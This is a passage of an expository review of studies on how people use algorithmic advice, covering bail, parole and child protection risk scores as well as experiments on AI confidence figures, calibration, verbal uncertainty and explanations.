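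Judges can follow recommendations more often without making better decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested whether a score improved judges' decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and eight facts about the defendant's criminal history, along with a recommendation for or against cash bail.

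Random assignment avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose judges see risk scores for one randomly assigned group of 1,000 defendants but not for another. The number who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups. If judges release 600 of these people without cash bail in the group with scores and 580 in the group without, the scores have prevented about 20 unnecessary cash bails. The unknown total isn't needed for this estimate because it cancels out when the groups are compared.

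When the judge didn't see the algorithm's recommendation, the decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, so the judge still went against it in about a quarter of cases. The score made no clear difference to how often the judge was wrong. Errors included both unnecessary cash bail and releases followed by a new arrest.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the score never made the decision by itself. When it favoured release and the judge set cash bail, no one knows what would have happened if the defendant had been released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results that always following the score could have produced. Even the best would have included more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. But the judge was clearly better overall only if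 one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. If the two errors are equally bad, the data don't show which was better overall, although the judge did better for non-white defendants.

This result and the finding that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the two studies tested different things. In Wisconsin, the recommendation used its own cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still lead to worse decisions if its cut-off is too strict.

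All the cases in the original trial also went to a single judge, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). With more cases, we would learn more about that judge but little about judges in general, and that judge could be one of the few who beat an algorithm. The results come from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final findings.

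Their definition of a correct decision is also narrow. They count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have been arrested again after release without it. But some defendants pay, go free, and may commit the same crime anyway.

### Overrides by parole officers and hiring managers

People on parole are already out of prison, so whatever the officer decides, researchers can see whether they are arrested again. But researchers still don't know what the same person would have done under different supervision.

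Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parolees in Georgia, where an algorithm recommended one of three levels of supervision based on a score from 1 to 10. They focused on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 15% of them and lighter supervision for 11%. After adjustment for recorded differences, those given stricter supervision than recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years than those whose officers followed the algorithm. Lighter supervision made no clear difference.

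Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers used their discretion well. They argue that officers were stricter with people they considered more dangerous, so the real benefit was probably larger than the estimate. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The people who received stricter supervision had more past arrests for violence, but they were also older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crimes. They may have been less likely to be arrested again even without stricter supervision. The researchers say officers were assigned to parolees at random, but each officer still chose whose score to override, so random assignment doesn't remove this problem.

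Even if the stricter supervision prevented crime, it might have worked just as well for anyone. To show that the officers used good judgment in choosing people for it, the researchers would need to find that it helped those people more than it would have helped others with the same score.

Employers also face selective labels, since they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li compared hiring managers in 2018 and found that those who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires, as Angelova and colleagues report. This suggests that the extra overrides did more harm than good on average. But some managers may have made good overrides, as some bail judges seem to have done, and an average across managers would not show this.

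## Child protection workers and risk scores

The best evidence that people can override an algorithm well comes from child protection in the United States. Teachers, doctors, police officers and neighbours call a hotline when they suspect a child is being abused or neglected. Agencies can't visit every family, so their staff use the call and the family's records to decide which reports to investigate. An investigator visits the home and may offer services or, in the worst cases, ask a court to remove the child. Staff can leave a child in danger if they wrongly dismiss a report, but needless investigations can be traumatic for families.

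Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for these decisions in August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool used hundreds of facts from county records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, to predict whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would enter foster care. It turned the predictions into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score of any child in the report. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, but a supervisor could still decide against an investigation. The law required staff to investigate some serious allegations, so the studies below leave those out.

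### A software fault in Allegheny County

After the launch, a software fault fed wrong data into some of the scores. Database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures, so a parent with a long record could appear to have none. The wrong scores were usually too low. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they could still see the correct records in the county's database.

The county later recalculated the scores, so researchers could study how workers had responded to wrong ones. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared cases in which workers had seen similar scores but the correct scores differed. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool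 blindly, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators opened a case for services after more than half of their visits in the cases scored too low, compared with 15% of their visits in the others.

Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

These comparisons show that workers didn't follow the scores blindly, but not that they noticed the errors. Someone who never looked at the score would also investigate more of the cases in which it was too low, because those families were at higher risk and their records showed it. Workers did pay some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58%, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. But workers could have produced both results without spotting a wrong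 score, by always giving the score a little weight and relying mostly on their own reading of the file.

Workers investigated cases that deserved a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low. This is harder to explain if they gave every score the same weight, because they should then have investigated these cases less often when the scores were lower.

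However, the fault did not affect cases at random. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used regressions to control for the type of allegation and the worker who took the call. Compared with cases that had the same correct score and no error, cases scored too low had 1.7 times the odds of being investigated and, once investigated, 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. They were therefore riskier than even the correct score implied, and this extra risk may have offset the effect of the low scores. Workers still deserve credit for recognising the risk, which they must have learned about from the call or the records.

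The later analysis is less reassuring about mistaken flags. It includes only 41 of them, so the margin of error on the 57% rate is about 15 points either way. The right comparison is with similar cases that had correct scores, because correctly flagged families were at higher risk. Mistakenly flagged cases had about 2.4 times the odds of investigation of those similar cases (p = 0.02, which misses the researchers' own threshold of 0.01), and they seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues see this as a hint of automation bias, perhaps because workers needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a flag.

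De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers coped with the fault only because many of them had learned the job without the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* by comparing 11 senior workers, who had been there before the tool's launch, with 16 who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff. When an unflagged score was too low, all three groups were 14 to 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the same score was correct. The newer workers followed the scores slightly more closely, with each extra point raising their chance of investigating by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior workers. Supervisors made the final decisions in all these cases, which may have hidden some differences between the groups.

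Scores that were too high had much less effect. Workers were only about 4 percentage points less likely to investigate these cases than cases where the same score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that such errors may be harder to spot, and that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about visiting a family needlessly.

The fault was fairly easy for workers to catch, because the tool had the wrong data and the right data was a few clicks away. An algorithm can also make a bad prediction when it has all the right data, and a worker can't discover that by checking the records.

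### A smaller racial gap

Another study of the Allegheny tool is often cited as evidence that people correct an algorithm's bias. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), led by a different Cheng, compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every child with a score of 15 or more:

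| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers before the tool** | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| **Workers with the tool** | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| **Algorithm alone (hypothetical)** | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The workers' gap of 9 points was smaller than the algorithm's 20, but the 20-point gap comes from a policy the county never used. The gap was 11.3 points before the tool arrived. The researchers chose a cut-off of 15 because the tool labelled such scores "high risk" and because it gives an overall investigation rate close to the real one. That cut-off also gives the second-largest gap of any from 10 upwards, though the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off in that range.

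The gap can shrink without decisions becoming more accurate. Suppose workers had followed the algorithm in a random half of cases and decided the rest by lottery, with the same odds for every child. The gap would have fallen to 10 points without anyone using judgment. Something a little like this may have happened. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the scores differently for Black and white children. They attribute the smaller gap to workers' use of other information, which may be a much better basis for decisions than a lottery.

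Some of the gap may also be justified. If poverty or other hardships put more Black children in danger, equal investigation rates would leave more of them without help. But if the records reflect years of excessive reporting of Black families, even a gap of 9 points may be too large. It's impossible to tell from the rates alone which is the case.

Cheng and colleagues tried to measure accuracy by counting an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months. But the decision to investigate affects these outcomes, since a child is less likely to enter foster care if nobody investigates. This is a version of the selective labels problem in the bail studies. The algorithm predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did, but after observing and interviewing 13 staff, the researchers concluded that the workers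 had a different goal. The workers considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan call this comparison with the algorithm "purely theoretical". Vaithianathan led the development of this family of tools. Their paper, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), instead compares decisions before and after the launch, using 79,725 reports. The racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points, from about 11 points. Both kinds of error became less common for Black and white children, judging by how many later entered foster care. The gap narrowed mostly among high-risk reports, where the tool recommended an investigation by default. This is evidence that the tool made workers' decisions more consistent, but it provides little evidence about whether their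 overrides were good.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the most informative trial. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups. Teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years, but only for families in one of the groups. About 170 workers took part, and their notes show that they consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

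The tool relied mainly on the family's history with child protection. It didn't use the new report, so a family with a long history could get a high score even if the new report was trivial. The workers knew this. The tool also gave no recommendation, and managers had trained staff not to decide on the score alone.

The researchers then checked hospital records across the state for signs of harm. These records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, which avoids much of the selective labels problem. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21% in the group with scores, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The margin of error runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills also combined six measures, including injuries, emergency admissions and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

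The evidence is encouraging but fragile. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. A simple count of the relevant hospital visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100), and none of the six measures is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level, though all six moved in the right direction. Neither new hotline reports nor the number of children entering foster care clearly changed, but the trial was too small to detect moderate changes in foster care entries.

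Workers achieved this without investigating more families. In both groups, they investigated about 30% of children and were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as one with a low score. Anyone who measured reliance by how closely decisions matched the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The scores seem to have changed which children workers chose to investigate at each level of risk. Among children whose families workers decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p ≈ 0.07). Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk at the start, so workers with scores probably failed to investigate fewer of the children in danger. Investigators also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the group without them.

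The size of the effect is somewhat surprising. Suppose the scores led teams to investigate a different tenth of all the children, and that not investigating the children they replaced did no harm. To lower the average harm among all the children by 0.05 standard deviations, the new investigations would have to reduce harm by an average of half a standard deviation. Half a standard deviation is about the difference in harm between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't. A few very large successes could produce such an average, and the number of children with the most extreme levels of harm did fall sharply. But the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

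The teams' notes suggest how a score could help people who didn't follow it. Teams with scores were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and were also more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from cases in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left workers more time to consider what had changed. They can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded workers to look at the history. But when teams tried to look up a score and the system was down, the children did no better than those in the group without scores.

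### What the algorithm would have done alone

The law didn't allow the algorithm to make decisions, so the trial had no group in which it did. Grimon and Mills estimated the result from the group without scores. They ranked these children by score and imagined investigating the top 30%, the same share that workers investigated. This gives four kinds of cases:

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
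|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | outcome known | assume the child would have done just as well without an investigation |
| **Workers did not investigate** | subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred | outcome known |

The assumption in the top right favors the algorithm unless investigations often do damage. If investigations protect children, some of those children would have come to more harm without them. For the bottom left, the researchers tested a range of possible benefits from investigation, from none to very large, and assumed that every child would benefit equally unless there was no harm left to prevent.

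For any assumed benefit below one standard deviation, which Grimon and Mills consider realistic, workers with scores did better than the algorithm alone, though the difference is not statistically significant. With larger benefits, the two did about equally well. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together probably outperformed either alone. The comparison with the algorithm is much less certain than the comparison with workers who had no scores. It depends on the assumed benefit, and the result for workers with scores is itself uncertain.

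The comparison also applies only to this algorithm, which had no information about the new report. An algorithm that used the caller's description might do much better alone.

A second analysis tested whether workers should have followed the scores more. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring investigations at that score might have helped many of them. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference). Once workers could see the scores, they seem to have found many of the children in danger without such a rule, which left little for it to add.

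### What workers said about the scores

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found less favourable results in Douglas County, also in Colorado. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, they analysed transcripts of 41 recorded team meetings in which workers discussed 207 reports. In a randomly chosen share of the meetings, teams had access to a similar tool and were supposed to make a first assessment, look at the score, and then make a final decision.

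When the score matched their assessment, workers accepted it, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. When the score disagreed, workers looked for reasons why it might be wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it missed the context. This looks like selective adherence, although some of the objections were sound. The tool did not take the new report into account, and one family with a score of 19 had a history that the agency had already investigated.

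Workers based other objections on guesses about how the score was calculated. They often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised it, although this tool didn't use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know what the scores meant.

Workers also ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The screen showed the chance of foster care at each score, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care within two years, compared with 35% for those scoring 20, so the 8 that one team dismissed was mildly reassuring.

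Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, a team saw a high score and decided to look into a case it had planned to drop. They also found no relationship between scores and decisions, and take this as confirmation that workers were explaining the scores away. This is weak evidence, because Grimon and Mills also found no relationship among teams that saw no scores. The transcripts also don't show whether the teams were right to stand by their decisions, because the study didn't follow the children afterwards.

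The two Colorado studies could both be right. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams looked at the score after hearing the report and before deliberating, so it could influence what they discussed. In Douglas County, teams had usually made up their minds by the time they looked at the score. The counties also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested whether the timing explains the results.

### Why the results differ from those in the courts

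Child protection workers seem to have used their discretion better than the bail judges, most of whom did worse than an algorithm. Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measured success. The bail study compared judges with the algorithm at predicting misconduct, which the algorithm was built to do. Grimon and Mills compared the health of children whose workers had scores with that of children whose workers didn't. If they had tested how well workers identified the children who would enter foster care, workers who investigated high-scoring and low-scoring cases equally often would probably have looked bad too.

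The Wisconsin trial with a single judge is a fairer comparison, because it also randomised access to a score. Neither trial establishes whether people did better than the algorithm alone. The main difference is that seeing the score seems to have helped the Colorado teams but not the judge.

Child protection workers also have legitimate aims beyond the outcome their tools predict. Of the Colorado children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, and another investigation might have done little for them. Workers may have chosen families for whom an investigation would make the most difference. Grimon and Mills find this consistent with their data, but they couldn't test it directly because nobody knows how much each child would have gained from an investigation. In the bail study, researchers tested several other aims that judges might have had, and these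 didn't explain most of the judges' poor results.

The Colorado workers could see nearly everything the tool used, plus the new report. The extra information probably helped them, as a patient's clinical history seems to have helped radiologists. But judges also had information that their algorithm didn't use, and only some used it well. No trial has compared child protection workers using a tool that includes the new report with workers using one that leaves it out.

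Knowing what the tool leaves out may matter as much as having the missing information. At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score only summarised a family's history, while workers in Douglas County often guessed wrongly about what had affected the score. The online forecasting experiments offer some support for this explanation, because people made smaller errors when they knew which factors the algorithm used.

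Group discussion may also help workers use the scores well. Grimon and Mills compared teams of different sizes and found no clear difference in how much the scores reduced harm, though larger teams did more to narrow some gaps between groups of children. The county didn't assign team sizes at random, and no one in the trial decided alone. Allegheny's workers coped with wrong scores without such team meetings, so discussion isn't essential for that.

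Workers in Allegheny can't have learned to correct the scores from seeing how cases turned out, either. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that after workers made their recommendations, the county didn't tell them what happened to the families.

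## Showing the algorithm's confidence or its reasons

One way to help people override only the wrong recommendations is to show them which ones are doubtful. Many algorithms estimate the probability that each answer is right, and the screen can display it as a confidence figure. A person could then accept the high-confidence recommendations and use her own judgment for the rest, without having to spot any errors herself.

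This works best if the figures are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the algorithm is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Suppose an algorithm answers 100 questions, and three versions of it give the same answers but display different confidence:

| | Right answers | Calibrated | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 easier questions** | 45 | 90% | 95% | 65% |
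| **50 harder questions** | 30 | 60% | 80% | 50% |

A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question might take the confidence figures at face value and accept any answer rated above 70%. With the calibrated version, she accepts the algorithm's answers to the easier questions, answers the harder ones herself, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. With the overconfident version she accepts everything and gets 75, and with the underconfident one she accepts nothing and gets 70.

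Calibration isn't enough. An algorithm that was right 75% of the time and displayed 75% for every question would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure wouldn't help a person decide which answers to reject. She also needs a more accurate alternative to the answers she rejects. If she were right on only 60% of the harder questions and the algorithm did at least as well, she would gain nothing by rejecting its answers to them.

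An overall accuracy rate, such as "this system is right 75% of the time", has the same limitation as a constant figure. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) cites an earlier experiment on detecting deception, in which people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Showing people the AI's accuracy made them accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. As with the used-car buyers, their accuracy rose, but they were not meaningfully better at telling right advice from wrong.

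The screen can also replace the single recommendation with a prediction set, a short list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. To build one, developers take past cases with known answers and find the algorithm score that 95% of the right answers exceed. For a new case, the screen lists every answer that scores above this cut-off. The longer the list, the less confident the algorithm is. The 95% is an average across all cases, so if four-fifths of cases were easy, the lists could contain the right answer in 99% of easy cases but only 79% of hard ones.

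Eleni Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should have to choose from the list, so that they needn't judge when to trust the algorithm. This helps by removing wrong answers but does harm when the right answer is missing from the list. If lists contain the right answer 95% of the time, someone who is right 70% of the time alone would gain from them only if she picked the right answer in more than about 74% of the cases where it was listed.

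### Tests of confidence figures

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Working alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. In each of 40 cases, workers made a prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of the workers also saw a well-calibrated confidence figure, stated as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

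Workers who saw the AI's confidence figures switched to its advice more often when its confidence was above 80%. The others switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The figures therefore helped people accept the advice that was more likely to be right, but didn't clearly improve people's final accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that cases that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too. Workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of the AI's confidence, so its being unsure was not a good reason to prefer their own answer. When the AI was confident, they usually agreed with it already, which left few mistakes to correct. Some workers knew a person's marital status when the AI didn't, but this made no clear difference. The experiment had only 36 people in each half, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

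Those figures were calibrated, and many real ones aren't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 126 people an AI that was right 70% of the time at recognising cities from photographs. Only its displayed confidence differed between the three groups:

| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
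|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 40% | 6.5 points |
| **70%** | 57% | 11.9 points |
| **80%** | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people about any miscalibration in the AI's confidence and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but participants also came to distrust the AI's answers. They rejected more right advice from the overconfident AI, and their results didn't clearly improve. The warning seems to have made people less willing to accept advice more than it helped them tell right advice from wrong.

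People can learn to correct an AI's confidence figures if the conditions are easy enough. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's guess about which colour of dots was most common, along with its confidence. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge whether the AI was right only by learning what its confidence meant. They saw the answer after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time, and someone who used its confidence perfectly would have judged 97% of trials correctly.

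| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 62% | 86% |
| **Overconfident** | 55% | 87% |
| **Underconfident** | 62% | 88% |
| **Reversed (lower when right)** | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the standard AI got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They went from accepting 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones to accepting 90% and 18%. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials.

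Li and Steyvers describe what people believe with the equation

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its displayed confidence,

where b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, a person adjusts both in proportion to how far her expectation was from the outcome. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. Someone with these values would treat a displayed 90% as 89%, but 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. She would take high figures nearly at face value and low ones not seriously enough. Real users seldom get an immediate answer after every case, and they have other things to think about besides the confidence figure.

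Miscalibrated confidence figures might even help. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people respond to advice, then altered the AI's displayed confidence to improve their final answers. Exaggerating it improved accuracy across tasks with images, text and tables. This makes sense if people give an AI's evidence too little weight. If someone gives it a quarter of its proper weight, the AI would have to display a true 70% as about 97% to have the right effect. But the gain could come entirely from people accepting more advice, and it might disappear once they learned that the figures were exaggerated.

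### Effects on people's confidence in themselves

To use an AI's confidence well, a person has to compare it with her own. The comparison becomes less useful if seeing the AI's confidence changes hers. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens. In the study, 270 people predicted incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. The participants were right about 64% of the time alone.

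When participants worked with an AI, their confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's confidence, even though they answered each question before seeing its answer. Their confidence stayed closer when they worked alone again, although their accuracy hadn't changed. The effect was weaker among people who learned after each question whether they were right. Every participant used the AI in the middle stage, so practice could account for some of the change.

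While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Moving closer to its confidence would therefore make them more overconfident. Among participants who could accept or reject the AI's advice, those whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy rejected right advice more often, accepted wrong advice less often and had lower final accuracy. These are only correlations, but they suggest a confident AI can make people trust themselves more and so ignore its advice.

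### When calibrated confidence still misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfect calibration can leave a sensible person unable to make the best decisions. They assume that someone who would act at given levels of her own confidence and the AI's would also act if either were higher. In some situations, no decision rule that fits this assumption gives the best results.

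For example, a doctor and an AI assess 400 patients. The doctor's suspicion of disease is either low or high, and the AI puts the chance of disease at 40% or 60%. Each combination occurs 100 times, and the table shows how many patients are ill:

| | Doctor's suspicion low | Doctor's suspicion high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI shows 40%** | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| **AI shows 60%** | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 |

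The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's suspicion is informative too, since 55% of the patients she flags are ill, compared with 45% of those she doesn't. But only 40% of the patients flagged by both are ill. This could happen if a harmless scar often led both to flag a patient, while patients flagged by only one usually had a real sign of disease that the other had missed.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to treat patients who look suspicious to either the doctor or the AI, but not to both. This is right for 300 of the 400 patients, or 75%. But a doctor who treats patients on one suspicion is unlikely to refuse to treat them on two. Without such a reversal, the best she can do is treat everyone who looks suspicious to her, the AI or both, which is right 70% of the time.

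To avoid this, the AI's confidence has to be aligned with the doctor's, so that the chance of disease never falls when either one's confidence rises and the other's doesn't fall. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition:

largest value of P(ill | a, h) − P(ill | a′, h′), where a′ ≥ a and h′ ≥ h.

Here a and a′ are the AI's levels of confidence that the patient is ill, and h and h′ are the doctor's levels of confidence. In the example, the error is 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points. If there are no violations, there is always a rule without reversals that does at least as well as any other rule.

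Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration, can achieve alignment. In the example, the AI would then show 10% or 80% when the doctor's suspicion was low, and 70% or 40% when it was high. If she treated everyone above 50%, she would be right 75% of the time. But the system would have to know her opinion before showing its figure. The figure would then already include her opinion, so if she adjusted it herself, she would count that opinion twice.

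Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four tasks using existing data. People with an AI did better than the AI alone in only one of them, recognising cities, which was also the task with the least misalignment. This is weak evidence, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability and could change their guess. In one group, the researchers created misalignment by choosing cards that pulled participants' impressions towards the AI's figure.

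When their first guess was the worse one, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But these groups had also seen different cards, so alignment wasn't the only difference. A better-controlled comparison kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI's figures for each level of participants' confidence. This improved final guesses by only about 2 points, and the evidence was strong only for rounds in which the first guess was already the better one. The recalibration had removed a little under half of the maximum alignment error, so a better method might improve guesses more.

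A system could also learn about its users. Gor and colleagues, who ran the quiz tournaments, recommend highlighting confident AI answers on subjects where a player has struggled before.

### Confidence in words

Language models can express confidence in words as well as numbers, and people respond strongly to the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time with "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". Expressions of doubt can improve discernment only if the model uses them when it is more likely to be wrong.

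By default, a language model's answers convey little of the available information about how reliable they are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o were to be right. They compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

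Discernment was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write versions that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were clearly better at judging which answers were right. But the answers people gave themselves, on the multiple-choice questions, were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model, and when they did change its answer, they were right 33%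 of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Outside an experiment, someone who recognised a doubtful answer could look it up or ask an expert, so better discernment might be more useful there.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people in which a model's expressions of uncertainty improved people's answers to medical questions. First-person phrases worked best. People relied less on the model's wrong answers.

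Developers can't rely on a language model to put a good probability into the right words, though. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that language models use similar wording for similar probabilities, but the wording often conveys the wrong level of confidence.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation could improve discernment by revealing a flaw in the algorithm's reasoning, or it could just make the advice more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations using reviews and the law-school questions described earlier. They found that people with the AI's help often did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

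Two other experiments found no benefit from explanations. Zhang and colleagues showed nine people a chart of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the AI's prediction. They didn't rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, and their accuracy didn't improve, but the group was too small to rule out a useful effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

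Explanations can help when checking an answer is easier than working it out. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the explanation let them check the AI's route quickly. Explanations that took more effort to check helped less. Larger payments also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain.

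The maze results probably reflect better discernment, because someone who follows a proposed route can see whether it hits a wall. Many real explanations can't be checked this way. If a risk score is explained by a defendant's past arrests, a judge can confirm the arrests, but confirming them won't settle whether the defendant will be arrested again. An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such explanations can hide a model's failures and give users unjustified confidence.

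With factual claims, people can check the sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made people rely on it more, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence directly on the screen. They gave 208 people eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, half of which were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, and everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. The groups differed only in the explanation they saw:

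| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons for the AI's uncertainty** | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| **Reasons for the verdict** | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| **None** | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

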